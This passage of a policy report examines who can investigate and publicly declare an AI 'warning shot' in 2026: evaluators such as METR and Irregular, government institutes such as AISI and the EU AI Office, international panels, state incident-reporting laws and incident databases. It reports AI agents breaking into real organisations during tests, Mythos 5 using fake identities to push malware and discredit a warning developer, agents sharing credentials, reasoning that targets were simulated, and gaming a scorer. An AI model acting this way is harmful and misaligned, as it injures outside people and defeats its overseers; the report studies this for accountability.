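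But readers can't check most of METR's reasoning about the speed of research. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other AI developers. METR could share its main conclusions freely, and it published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. The public therefore has to trust METR, which is better than having to trust Anthropic because METR has less to gain from the answer.

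Publication terms vary a lot, even between projects at the same company. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under terms that allowed Anthropic to veto the whole review, though it removed nothing. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, Anthropic promised a METR team "employee-like access". Сизов (2026) writes in a Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, that six researchers have company laptops, office space and internal tools under this arrangement. Сизов adds that Anthropic can't veto their reports and can require redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture.

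| METR's project | Access | Company's control over publication | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face attack, at OpenAI | Six days on site, with data that OpenAI supplied | Could redact anything non-public | Published 26 August |
| Review of Anthropic's misalignment risks | Anthropic's internal risk report only | Could veto or redact | Published 20 October, with no redactions |
| Speed of Anthropic's research | Eleven weeks, with interviews and internal data | Could redact anything non-public | Published 5 November, with most of the key evidence removed |
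| Anthropic's four break-ins | Eight weeks, extendable, with wide access to transcripts and staff | No veto, if the October terms apply | Apparently none by early December |

Under the October terms, METR can also say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. This could matter more than the laptops, because readers who can't see the redacted text can still draw conclusions if METR objects to the redaction.

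Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. A team that works in Anthropic's offices, on its computers and with its free tokens comes close to operational dependence. Gyges's strongest point is that Anthropic can end the arrangement at any time. METR could protest publicly but couldn't insist on staying.

### When an evaluator investigates itself

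METR at least investigated other organisations' systems, whereas Irregular, the contractor that built the tests behind Anthropic's and Meta's incidents, examined its own. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* focuses on a test in which a model had to help a malicious employee steal data from a medium-sized company. The engineers had made up the company's name, and their initial review missed that it matched a real domain. The test's instructions gave internal addresses for the fictional target, but internet access was on, and in a few runs models attacked the real domain.

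Irregular could explain details its customers might not have known, such as how it chose the name. It also admitted human error. It said that such incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps, and that it normally has only two or three days to run a set of tests.

Irregular's judgement about the models is less convincing. It doesn't believe that the incident shows anything notable about any particular model's capabilities or behaviour, because the real site was poorly protected and most frontier models could easily have broken in. That is a good reason to think the incident reveals little about capabilities, but how easily a model can break into a site has no bearing on whether it should try. Anthropic also found large differences in how willing its models were to cause harm when it tested them in a similar exercise. Irregular sells its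 services to AI developers, who would probably like to hear that their models did nothing unusual.

Irregular's other choices also favoured its customers. It reassured readers that it had no evidence of a breach of any customer's systems, but the organisations the models attacked weren't its customers. It waited to publish until the relevant customers had commented. It described all the disclosures after 30 July as the same underlying issue and "not materially separate incidents". That makes sense to an engineer looking for one fault to fix, but each organisation with stolen data would probably count its own break-in separately.

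METR has the same conflict when it checks its own work. In August, METR (2026) reported that an initial scan of its evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking outsiders, and promised a fuller update. The finding may well be right, but it would be more convincing if another evaluator had done the scan.

### Working without access

Most academics will never have inside access to an AI company, but they can examine what companies publish. When Anthropic released the Mythos 5 transcript, it invited others to build on its analysis. At several points in the transcript, the model noticed signs that it was on the real internet, then reasoned that its next step would work whether the environment was real or simulated. A careful reader can find these passages without running any model, and they are hard to reconcile with an honest mistake.

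Researchers can also examine the test. ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40% of its target programs are impossible to break into through the intended flaw, and Wijk and colleagues found that impossible tasks drove agents to look for ways to cheat. Anyone with the test programs can study this without OpenAI's transcripts.

Replication is harder because nobody can responsibly let a model attack real companies to see what it does. Academics have to simulate a similar exercise, which they can run on publicly available models. If models from several developers misbehave, that is evidence of a wider pattern. But Anthropic's newer models took harmful actions in such an exercise only after stating that it was a simulation, so the result doesn't show what they would do to real targets.

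Rare behaviour is also easy for outsiders to miss. At the rate Irregular gave, someone who read 1,300 randomly chosen transcripts would have at most a 12% chance of finding a break-in. An academic who found none in a sample that size would therefore have learned little. Companies would have to search all their records, or let outsiders do it.

A consensus of experts cannot make up for missing facts either. If a university had polled a hundred AI professors on 22 July, most would probably have repeated OpenAI's statement that the agents were trying to get the test's answers. Academics could contribute more after investigators have published the facts, by studying the questions that the agreement with OpenAI excluded. Finding out whether similar behaviour is common, and whether it gets worse as models improve, depends largely on evidence from many models. A university panel could weigh that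 evidence without OpenAI's permission, and it could include people who doubt that AI poses a catastrophic risk.

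## Can government institutes and international panels declare one?

Government institutes can speak officially, unlike METR or a university panel. One of them has the legal power to demand evidence, while the rest see only what AI companies agree to show them.

### Who can compel an AI company?

Britain founded AISI in 2023 as a research body without regulatory powers. It can test models before release only if developers agree, and this year Anthropic withheld its newest model. In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, published by the Prime Minister's Office on 30 November 2026, the government still asks companies to be transparent and offers them AISI's help with evaluation.

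In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed its US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The department told it to make voluntary agreements with developers, serve as industry's main contact in government and guard American companies against burdensome foreign rules. On 4 August 2026 the White House showed leading developers a new framework for evaluating models before release. Some outlets reported that the administration didn't plan to publish the framework, according to CyberScoop's *AISI, OpenAI report more ‘unsanctioned’ model hacks*. If so, outsiders may not learn what the companies have to hand over.

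Japan's AI Safety Institute is part of the Information-technology Promotion Agency and mostly writes guidance on testing. The country's 2025 AI law lets the government investigate and give advice but sets no penalties.

The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, has much stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents and information, and the Office can evaluate a model, with access to the source code if necessary. A company that refuses or supplies misleading information risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

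| Institute | Can it compel developers? | Access to models and records | Technical staff | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI (UK) | No | By agreement, often with safeguards switched off | More than 100 in 2025 | Inside government; works closely with the developers it tests |
| CAISI (US) | No, under its 2025 terms | By agreement | A smaller team within the national standards agency | Inside the Commerce Department, which promotes American industry |
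| EU AI Office | Yes | By legal demand | Some, and it can appoint outside experts | Inside the Commission, which also promotes European AI |
| AI Safety Institute (Japan) | No | By agreement | A small team | Inside an agency that promotes information technology |

The AI Act also lets a scientific panel issue something close to a warning judgement. The panel's members are independent experts who are barred from taking instructions from anyone. They can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" when they have reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU. "Reason to suspect" is a low threshold, which suits a warning. But the alert goes to the Office, which does not have to tell the public, and the Act might not cover unreleased models.

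### When AISI's own test went wrong

On 28 July 2026, AISI's security staff noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. AISI had been comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for agents to break into. It had run seven models a total of 122 times, with internet access turned on and the developers' anti-hacking filters turned off. On 4 August it published its *Incident Report* and a technical report, INC-2026-07-28-01. In 10 of the runs, agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

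In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried to plant malware in an open-source project whose maintainers had no connection to the test. It researched them, opened GitHub accounts under false names, submitted the code and endorsed it from its other accounts. SC Media identified the project as myNetwork and the person who warned the maintainer as Sinan Can Demir, 24. The agent tried to discredit him from another false account. It also rewrote the code's history, claimed to have included the malware by accident and timed further endorsements to look independent, according to The Record's *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers*. The maintainer refused the code.

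Agents in separate runs also found each other through GitHub and shared credentials and instructions, much as OpenAI's agents had done on their message boards. One wrote rules for the others, asking them not to use up a shared request limit.

AISI witnessed all this, investigated it and ran the test that had failed. It had an obvious reason to blame the models, but it admitted several mistakes of its own. It had allowed internet access when models were weaker and hadn't reconsidered quickly enough. It had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran, and it hadn't told the agents to stay away from real people. In some runs it had also misconfigured the task, so the agent wrongly believed it couldn't succeed without going out of bounds. AISI added that this didn't fully explain the behaviour, because agents also misbehaved in some runs with the right instructions.

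AISI was also more careful about causes than Anthropic had been five days earlier. It said its evidence on what the agent believed was mixed and that it was still investigating. By waiting, it avoided having to retract a diagnosis later.

Other parts of the report present AISI more favourably. It twice describes the behaviour as arising in a "controlled evaluation", an odd term for a test in which agents deceived strangers for up to three days before anyone noticed. It also states, correctly, that the overwhelming majority of the 122 runs went as intended, but Mythos 5 misbehaved in 9 of its 43 runs, or 21%. The AI Incident Database's *AI Security Institute (United Kingdom)* lists AISI as the deployer in the incident, although AISI normally examines other deployers.

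AISI contained the incident within about an hour of the alert, told GitHub and the users involved, and began scanning about 40,000 earlier test samples for similar behaviour. The Record asked the Cabinet Office whether anyone had contacted the police, but it didn't immediately answer. AISI also asked METR for an independent review and has been sharing its transcripts, but METR doesn't appear to have published any findings by early December.

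AISI's August report comes close to declaring a warning shot. It doesn't use the term, but it makes much the same judgement. It sets out facts and causes and concludes that the incident shows "a direction of travel that warrants immediate attention" because such behaviour could become more common as models improve. It also warns that in several cases only human vigilance stopped the agent from succeeding.

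### How the companies' accounts compare

Unusually, the companies had to rely on AISI's records. OpenAI (2026) said AISI told it about the incident on 3 August, six days after AISI discovered it and one day before publishing. The short notice made it harder for OpenAI to investigate, but also to press for changes.

The accounts agree on the main facts. OpenAI confirmed its model's two actions and gave more detail. GPT-5.6 Sol had picked up a GitHub access token that another developer's agent had left in public, and had exposed a server containing attack code to the internet, though the setup didn't work. OpenAI stressed that the test used reduced safeguards and that AISI hadn't told the agents how they could use the internet. It also acknowledged that the instructions had named the networks the agents were allowed to attack, which weakens that excuse.

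Anthropic's first statement was mostly about testing. It called for a "broader conversation" on how to evaluate capable agents safely, as Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* reported. At the end of August, Anthropic pointed out that AISI had deliberately given the model internet access. By October it wrote that the actions "impacted real people and organizations". This is blunter than AISI's summary, in which the institute emphasised that the attempts had failed and that it had found no resulting harm. Both are accurate, because lying to a maintainer and wasting his time affects him even if his software isn't damaged.

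### What AISI could find out, and what it couldn't

AISI published its diagnosis in October, after experiments on the models. When an agent's history grows too long, its software replaces the history with a summary. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) returned Mythos 5 to the moment before it submitted the malicious code, edited its summary and let it continue. A simulator supplied all the responses so that the model couldn't reach anyone.

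Each edit suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person or that the internet was real. After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. But it kept attacking in every sample, even after 16 edits. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

In Anthropic's September experiments, by contrast, Mythos 5 always gave up its original route once told that the host was live. The two teams studied different incidents and presented the evidence differently, so both results may be right. Without AISI's work, though, the public would have had only Anthropic's milder result.

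Järviniemi and colleagues concluded that Mythos 5 was probably engaging in motivated reasoning, meaning that it favoured whatever conclusion let it continue. For example, it inferred that the project's maintainer must be an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use such assistants. They listed 15 kinds of invalid argument, all supporting the view that the maintainer was simulated, whereas a model that was merely bad at weighing evidence should sometimes have erred the other way.

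They also looked for a wider pattern, which OpenAI's agreement with METR had left out. They tested eight models on 100 simulated hacking challenges and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Model | Developer | Tried to deliver malicious code |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% |
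| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% |

This is the kind of evidence a warning judgement needs. The rate rose with each newer OpenAI model, from zero to 32%, but fell sharply among Anthropic's models after Mythos 5. Neither trend is easy to interpret. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that the responses it was getting were fabricated, so it might behave differently towards real people. Anthropic's newer models often raised the possibility that someone was testing their alignment, whereas Mythos 5 did so in only 2% of its runs.

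*Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (XenoSpectrum, 2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why the newer models did better. The improvement could come from better training, in which case the problem may be shrinking, or from greater awareness of being tested, in which case the models may only have learned when to behave. AISI had the models' full reasoning and could run them without their hacking filters, but it had no information about how the companies had trained them and said it couldn't settle the question.

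The EU AI Office could demand training records, but it doesn't appear to have published an investigation of this kind. The institute with the best published research currently can't compel companies to hand over the missing evidence.

### Working for a government

AISI needs the companies' goodwill. Its website advertises a deeper research partnership with Google DeepMind, whose models it also evaluates. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) described it as treading a delicate path as calls for regulation grow. AISI's findings on Mythos 5 were harsh even though it was working closely with Anthropic at the time, which suggests it hasn't become lenient. But an institute that expects to test the next model may hesitate to announce that the current one is a danger to the world.

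AISI isn't independent of ministers either. In July, the Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026) announced a taskforce to put AI at the centre of government. In September, AISI's vice-chair, Jade Leung, also became the taskforce's security adviser, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). This gives AISI's warnings a route to the prime minister, but it also means one of AISI's leaders advises a body whose purpose is to get more use out of AI.

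Ministers can want to raise alarm as well as to reassure people. On 29 November AISI wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", although this was highly uncertain. It also said there was no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reported that Burnham quoted the letter to a parliamentary committee the next day while arguing for a G20 agreement on AI. The letter is the starkest warning AISI has given, but it doesn't declare any event a warning shot, because it concerns AI's general course, particularly AI that builds its own successors.

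The public was able to read AISI's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) because it suited the prime minister to release it. Burnham asked AISI to publish the letter, and its official page names his office as the publisher. If AISI wrote a similar letter to a prime minister who was about to announce a large deal with an AI company, perhaps nobody outside government would know it existed.

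Burnham was less cautious than his experts about a specific event. He told the committee there was evidence that AI had assisted a cyberattack on the work and pensions ministry the week before. His office said investigations were continuing and gave the "speed and nature of the attack" as the reason for suspecting AI. This is the same inference as in the invented hospital case, and it may be correct. But AISI spent nearly three months investigating the causes of an incident for which it had every transcript. If Burnham is wrong, people may trust the next official warning less.

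A change of government can quickly reshape an institute. CAISI lost the word "safety" from its name five months after the US presidency changed hands. Burnham reorganised Whitehall when he took office in July. The Record reported in August that the Cabinet Office now oversees AISI, but AISI's website still described it as part of the science department. Staff who don't know which minister they will answer to next year have a reason to avoid controversy.

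Secrecy is another problem, because an institute that works with intelligence agencies may have the best evidence but be unable to show it. Even AISI limited the unredacted transcripts of its own test to a small number of researchers. Allies might accept a finding based on classified material, but rivals won't. In September 2025 CAISI reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were less capable and less secure than American ones, and the US commerce secretary presented this as proof of American dominance. Even if the measurements were sound, Beijing would now have little reason to believe CAISI if it declared that a Chinese model had caused a warning shot, and Washington would doubt a Chinese institute for the same reason.

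### Did any government investigate the Hugging Face attack?

No government body appears to have published its own findings on the attack. The FBI knew of it within days, but the purpose of a criminal inquiry is to find someone to charge, and it may never produce a public account. The European Commission and members of Congress asked questions, but the AI Act requires the Commission to protect confidential business information in the answers. AISI published a detailed report on its own incident within a week, but had published nothing on this one by the end of the summer. Järviniemi and colleagues later cited incidents involving OpenAI's models as similar to AISI's, but did not investigate them.

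The difference probably has more to do with access to transcripts than with courage. AISI had its own, but OpenAI controlled the transcripts of the Hugging Face attack.

### Panels with many governments behind them

An international panel could get around the distrust between states. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, which grew out of a 2023 summit in Britain. More than 100 experts contribute, and about 30 countries, including China, have nominated advisers. The report is the closest the field has to an agreed statement of the evidence. Still, Britain's AISI hosts its secretariat, and the US government backed the first edition in January 2025 but declined to back the second in February 2026.

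The report reviews other people's published research and makes no policy recommendations. Its writers found a yearly edition too slow, so they issued two shorter updates in late 2025. They still can't question OpenAI's engineers or ask for a transcript.

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members the following February by 117 votes to 2. The members serve as individuals, and the rules limit how many can come from one country. No other scientific body on AI has as broad a mandate, but the United States, home to OpenAI and Anthropic, cast one of the two votes against the appointments.

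The panel's main task is an annual report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The General Assembly tied the first report to a meeting in Geneva in July 2026 and the next to one in New York in 2027. The Hugging Face attack became public in mid-July, so the annual cycle was very poorly timed for covering it. The panel can produce shorter briefs in between, but it has no power to obtain records from a company or a government.

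Both panels are better placed to judge whether an event is a warning than to establish the facts. They could ask whether AISI's 60% figure for Mythos 5 and the cooperation among OpenAI's agents come from the same weakness in training. Their members also include people from countries with no leading AI company to protect.

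## Do reporting laws give anyone the power to declare?

Neither panel can make a company report an incident, but some governments can. California already requires AI companies to report certain incidents to the state, New York and Illinois will do so from January 2027, and the EU's AI Act also has reporting rules. Yet California's law probably didn't require OpenAI to tell anyone when its agents attacked Hugging Face.

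### What companies have to report

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, applies to any developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Unauthorised access to a model's weights, or unauthorised changes to them or removal of them, that results in death or bodily injury.
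- Harm from a catastrophic risk that has become real.
- Loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury.
- A model's use of deception against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". Deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it doesn't count.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

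Summaries of SB 53 often make its reporting requirement sound broader than it is. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, wrote that companies must report unauthorised access that leads to "injuries or damages". The law's reporting section doesn't count property damage from stolen weights, though its whistleblower section, which has a separate definition, does. If thieves used a stolen model to do $900 million of property damage and hurt nobody, the developer wouldn't have to report the theft.

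The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, known as SB 315, use the same four categories. New York's original version was wider, listing the escape of model weights, the unauthorised use of a model and the critical failure of technical controls, according to National Law Review. The last category describes the Hugging Face attack well, but New York replaced the list in March 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity regulation in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB0315)* records that Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July. OpenAI's agents began breaking into Hugging Face five days later.

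The EU AI Act defines a "serious incident" as one that leads to a death or serious damage to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. This definition covers much smaller disasters than the American laws do, but Sidhu and colleagues point out that it leaves out near misses. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report these incidents to the EU AI Office, and a voluntary code of practice sets out how they can do so.

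| Law | Who receives the report | Usual deadline | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery | An anonymised yearly summary, from 2027 |
| RAISE Act (New York) | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has reason to believe, that an incident occurred | An anonymised yearly summary, from 2028 |
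| SB 315 (Illinois) | The state's emergency management agency and attorney general | 72 hours after the developer has reason to believe that an incident occurred | An anonymised yearly summary, by 2029 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | National authorities | 2 days for infrastructure disruption, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | No general duty to publish |
| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | EU AI Office | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code | No general duty to publish |

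In all three states, a developer must also alert the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours if it finds an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The states exempt incident reports from their public-records laws, so journalists can't obtain them through records requests.

### The developer decides first

A company has to report an incident only if it meets the legal definition, and the company is usually the first to judge whether it does. If the company decides that it doesn't, the state gets no report from the company to review. When a company does report, the American laws require little more than the date, a "short and plain statement" of what happened and the reasons the incident qualifies. Members of the public can file reports too, but the agencies don't have to review them, and outsiders seldom know what happens inside an AI company. Gomez and colleagues call this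 "detection asymmetry," meaning that developers see most of the early signs and have the least incentive to report them.

New York and Illinois partly deal with this by counting the reporting deadline from when a company knows enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, so it can't gain time by putting off a formal decision. A large developer that fails to report can be fined up to $1 million, or up to $3 million for repeat violations in New York and Illinois. But an attorney general has to find out about the incident before seeking a fine. Developers with annual revenue of $500 million or less also have to report, but the laws don't set a fine if they fail to.

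The deception category comes closest in these laws to defining a warning shot, because it covers behaviour that shows catastrophe has become more likely, even if no harm has occurred. To report such an incident, a developer would have to tell the state that its own model had deceived it (the causal finding) and that the danger had grown (the warning judgement). It would have 15 days to do so in California and 72 hours in the other two states. Both deadlines are shorter than the six weeks Anthropic took to decide that its models' break-ins were misaligned behaviour.

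### Why OpenAI probably didn't have to report the attack

The Hugging Face attack did not kill or injure anyone, and there is no sign that it did anything close to $1 billion of damage. That rules out every category except deception. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* also reported that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the exclusion applies only to the deception category, and only when the evaluation is "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI had designed its test to elicit hacking, not deception.

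Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, examined each element of the deception category. They thought the evaluation exclusion arguably didn't apply, because OpenAI hadn't planned for an attack on a real company. They found it harder to say whether the agents had deceived OpenAI, since nobody outside the company then knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. Increased catastrophic risk was the hardest element to satisfy, because an attack with limited financial harm and no injuries is far less severe than one that kills 50 people. They concluded that it was unclear whether the law applied.

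They were writing in July, and the case for reporting became stronger in August, when investigators found that the agents had attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool OpenAI's scorer. OpenAI called the attack a warning shot for the world, which is hard to reconcile with the view that it didn't demonstrate any increase in catastrophic risk. But OpenAI had known since 20 July that its agents were responsible. If the 15 days began then, they ran out on 4 August, three weeks before the investigators published their findings.

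Arnold and Llerena object that governments need incident reports to find out whether a model was deceptive or has become more dangerous, but under these laws a company doesn't have to report until it knows the answer. The less a company has investigated, the more easily it can conclude that it has nothing to report.

OpenAI may have reported the attack anyway. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had been in touch with law enforcement and other government authorities, according to KQED. If those authorities included California's Office of Emergency Services, the public has no right to see the report.

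The deception category would also miss some of the year's other incidents, because it covers only deception of the model's own developer. Mythos 5 was deceiving a stranger when it used false identities to push malware on a software maintainer, as was Claude when it sent a false murder tip to the Philadelphia police.

### The case for the law and the case against it

State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, still considers it a strong law but doesn't regard the work as finished. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed his previous AI safety bill, and Wiener told KQED that he had worked hard with Newsom on a bill that would have an impact "and that he would sign". According to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*, late amendments added the condition that weight theft and loss of control must cause death or injury. The gap was therefore probably one of the compromises needed to get any law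 passed.

SB 53 gives the state other ways to learn about danger. Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services summaries, normally every three months, of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. The law also bars them from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. A company that publicly played down a serious incident could therefore be fined, but $1 million is a small sum for OpenAI.

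Critics mostly object that the threshold for reporting is too high. If an AI model kills dozens of people, the government will hear about it without a reporting law. Arnold and Llerena want companies to report events that are unexpected, that reveal advanced capabilities in fields such as biology and hacking, or that expose failures of safety and security. They would let a company send a brief notice during the emergency and a full account afterwards. They also want agencies to have the power to investigate, since the lessons of the Hugging Face attack depended on details such as the agents' instructions and how well OpenAI had isolated the test.

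Hugging Face's chief executive called on 3 August for a law that would force AI companies to disclose attacks by their agents. On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to make developers monitor models during training and testing, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Developers would have to watch for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. The request came in the last days of the state's legislative session.

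Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI safety group Encode AI, welcomed the request but found OpenAI's claim to have supported SB 53 "a little funny". OpenAI hadn't backed the bill until Newsom signed it. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, thought the protections might be necessary, but told Quiroz-Gutierrez that stricter rules could create a "moat" around established companies because smaller rivals would struggle to pay for the extra staff and monitoring. OpenAI had made a similar argument against state rules a year earlier.

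OpenAI's wording has a different weakness. It fits the last incident too closely, so it would cover the attack on Hugging Face but not necessarily an agent that secretly copied its own weights out of OpenAI, because that agent would have got past only its own developer's security.

### Testing the rules on ten incidents

Gomez and colleagues tried to find out which incidents such rules would miss. Their flowchart has eight criteria that draw on AI law and reporting systems in health, finance and nuclear safety. An assessor first asks whether AI helped cause the incident and whether existing rules exclude it, as they often exclude military uses. The next criteria cover events that need immediate escalation, links to earlier incidents, and the type and severity of harm. The last three cover spread across borders, irreversible damage and near misses.

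They ran ten incidents through the flowchart, all from before the Hugging Face attack. It escalated five for international coordination:

- The Chinese espionage campaign that used Claude Code.
- The sexualised deepfakes made with Grok.
- Psychological harm to chatbot users.
- A series of Russian influence campaigns.
- A Russian-linked effort to plant propaganda in chatbots' training data.

Two incidents led only to an alert. In one, researchers needed less than three minutes to get into an exposed database with 1.5 million login tokens for AI agents. In the other, a coding agent publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its work. The flowchart discarded the other three: an alleged ricin plot in India in which nobody had confirmed AI's role, the Israeli military's use of AI to choose targets, and a school shooting. OpenAI's systems had allegedly flagged the shooter's conversations,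 but the company hadn't told the authorities. The flowchart discarded the shooting because AI hadn't helped cause it, even though a reporting law might be expected to catch a company's failure to pass on a warning.

This exercise revealed four patterns that lead laws to miss incidents. One is requiring reports only after harm occurs, when the danger comes earlier. A developer may see its model help someone make a biological weapon but never learn what that person did next. Health rules avoid this problem for a few diseases, such as smallpox, which countries must always report to the World Health Organization.

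Another problem is judging incidents one at a time, which would have hidden the scale of the Grok deepfakes. EU financial rules, by contrast, require banks to add together computer failures that have the same root cause.

Some thresholds are also hard to apply. An engineer can't easily tell from a server log whether a model has infringed "obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights". California's thresholds of 50 casualties and $1 billion are clear, but a breach that caused documented psychological harm to 10,000 people could fall below both.

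The remaining pattern is to look for separate events when the harm is continuous. OpenAI estimates that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. This didn't begin on a particular day, and there is no single incident to report. Gomez and colleagues suggest watching for abnormal changes, but that would first require agreement on what rate is normal.

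Their reading of the laws is useful, but their test of the flowchart is weak evidence that it works. They designed the flowchart, chose the incidents and judged the results, and they acknowledge that other assessors might have decided differently. Most of the ten incidents were already well known, so the test can't show how often the flowchart would raise a false alarm over ordinary incidents. Two of the escalations also look doubtful. The severity test requires harm at level 4 out of 5, but neither the deepfakes nor the psychological harm reached that level in any single category.

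The Hugging Face attack would probably have qualified for immediate escalation under the flowchart, as a loss of developer control. That is a better result than California's law produced, but someone at OpenAI would still have had to recognise the loss of control and report it.

### Employees and auditors

An employee might report an incident that the company doesn't. California bars frontier developers from silencing or punishing "covered employees" who have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law. In court, the employee has to show only that the disclosure probably contributed to the punishment. The company then needs clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel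 and update the employee every month on their response.

This protection is strong but covers few people. It applies only to employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer in another role who notices something alarming may have to rely on older, more general whistleblower laws. SB 53 protects disclosures only to the attorney general, federal authorities, and managers or certain colleagues inside the company. It doesn't mention journalists or outside investigators. OpenAI's dispute with the three researchers it dismissed in October was partly about contact with METR, and this section of SB 53 doesn't appear to protect employees who talk to METR.

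Illinois has similar rules and adds its emergency management agency to the list. New York's original law protected employees from retaliation, according to National Law Review, but the final RAISE Act has no whistleblower section.

From 2028, Illinois will also require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that supporters of such audits had failed to get them into the California and New York laws. The developer pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment can't depend on the result. The developer must give the auditor access to all the material they reasonably need, including unredacted documents. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

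The audit, however, covers a developer's published safety framework and its transparency reports, not the section of the law on reporting incidents, so an auditor won't be investigating a particular incident. But the framework has to explain how the company identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, and the company has to follow it. An auditor who found that staff had seen an alert and let the test continue, as happened at OpenAI in June, could report that they had broken the company's own rules. The report might come a year after the event, and the company could redact details to protect trade secrets or security.

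### A report is a private notice

In a report, a company tells an official what it thinks happened. The report would become a declaration only if someone with the power to check the account did so and then published a judgement. SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to review each report, but doesn't give the office the power to demand transcripts, question staff or examine a model. The office or the attorney general can pass a report to the governor, the legislature or the federal government. If the governor then announced a warning shot, the announcement would carry the state's authority but might be based entirely on a few sentences from the company.

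The European Commission can demand the evidence, but it has to protect confidential business information. Among the three states, New York could come closest to a public finding, because its new office can make rules and may consider requiring companies to publish more information after an incident. The office hasn't yet had the chance to use that power, and what companies publish would still need checking. None of the three state laws sets up an independent investigator, though bills elsewhere would create one. Wiener and lawmakers behind the New York and Illinois laws have called for an agreement between AI companies that third parties would verify, according to the California State Senate.

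California's first yearly summary is due from January 2027. It will cover a year in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google broke into the systems of real organisations. The summary can't name the companies, and it will include only incidents that someone reported and the state reviewed. If it lists none, readers won't be able to tell whether the companies judged that their incidents didn't qualify or failed to report ones that did.

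## What can incident databases certify?

California's summary won't name companies, but anyone can look up OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face in a public incident database. These databases collect news stories, company statements and court papers about AI going wrong. The people who run them have no access to company records, so they rely on what others have published. An entry is good evidence that somebody publicly alleged a harm, but much weaker evidence that the harm happened as described.

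### How an event gets in

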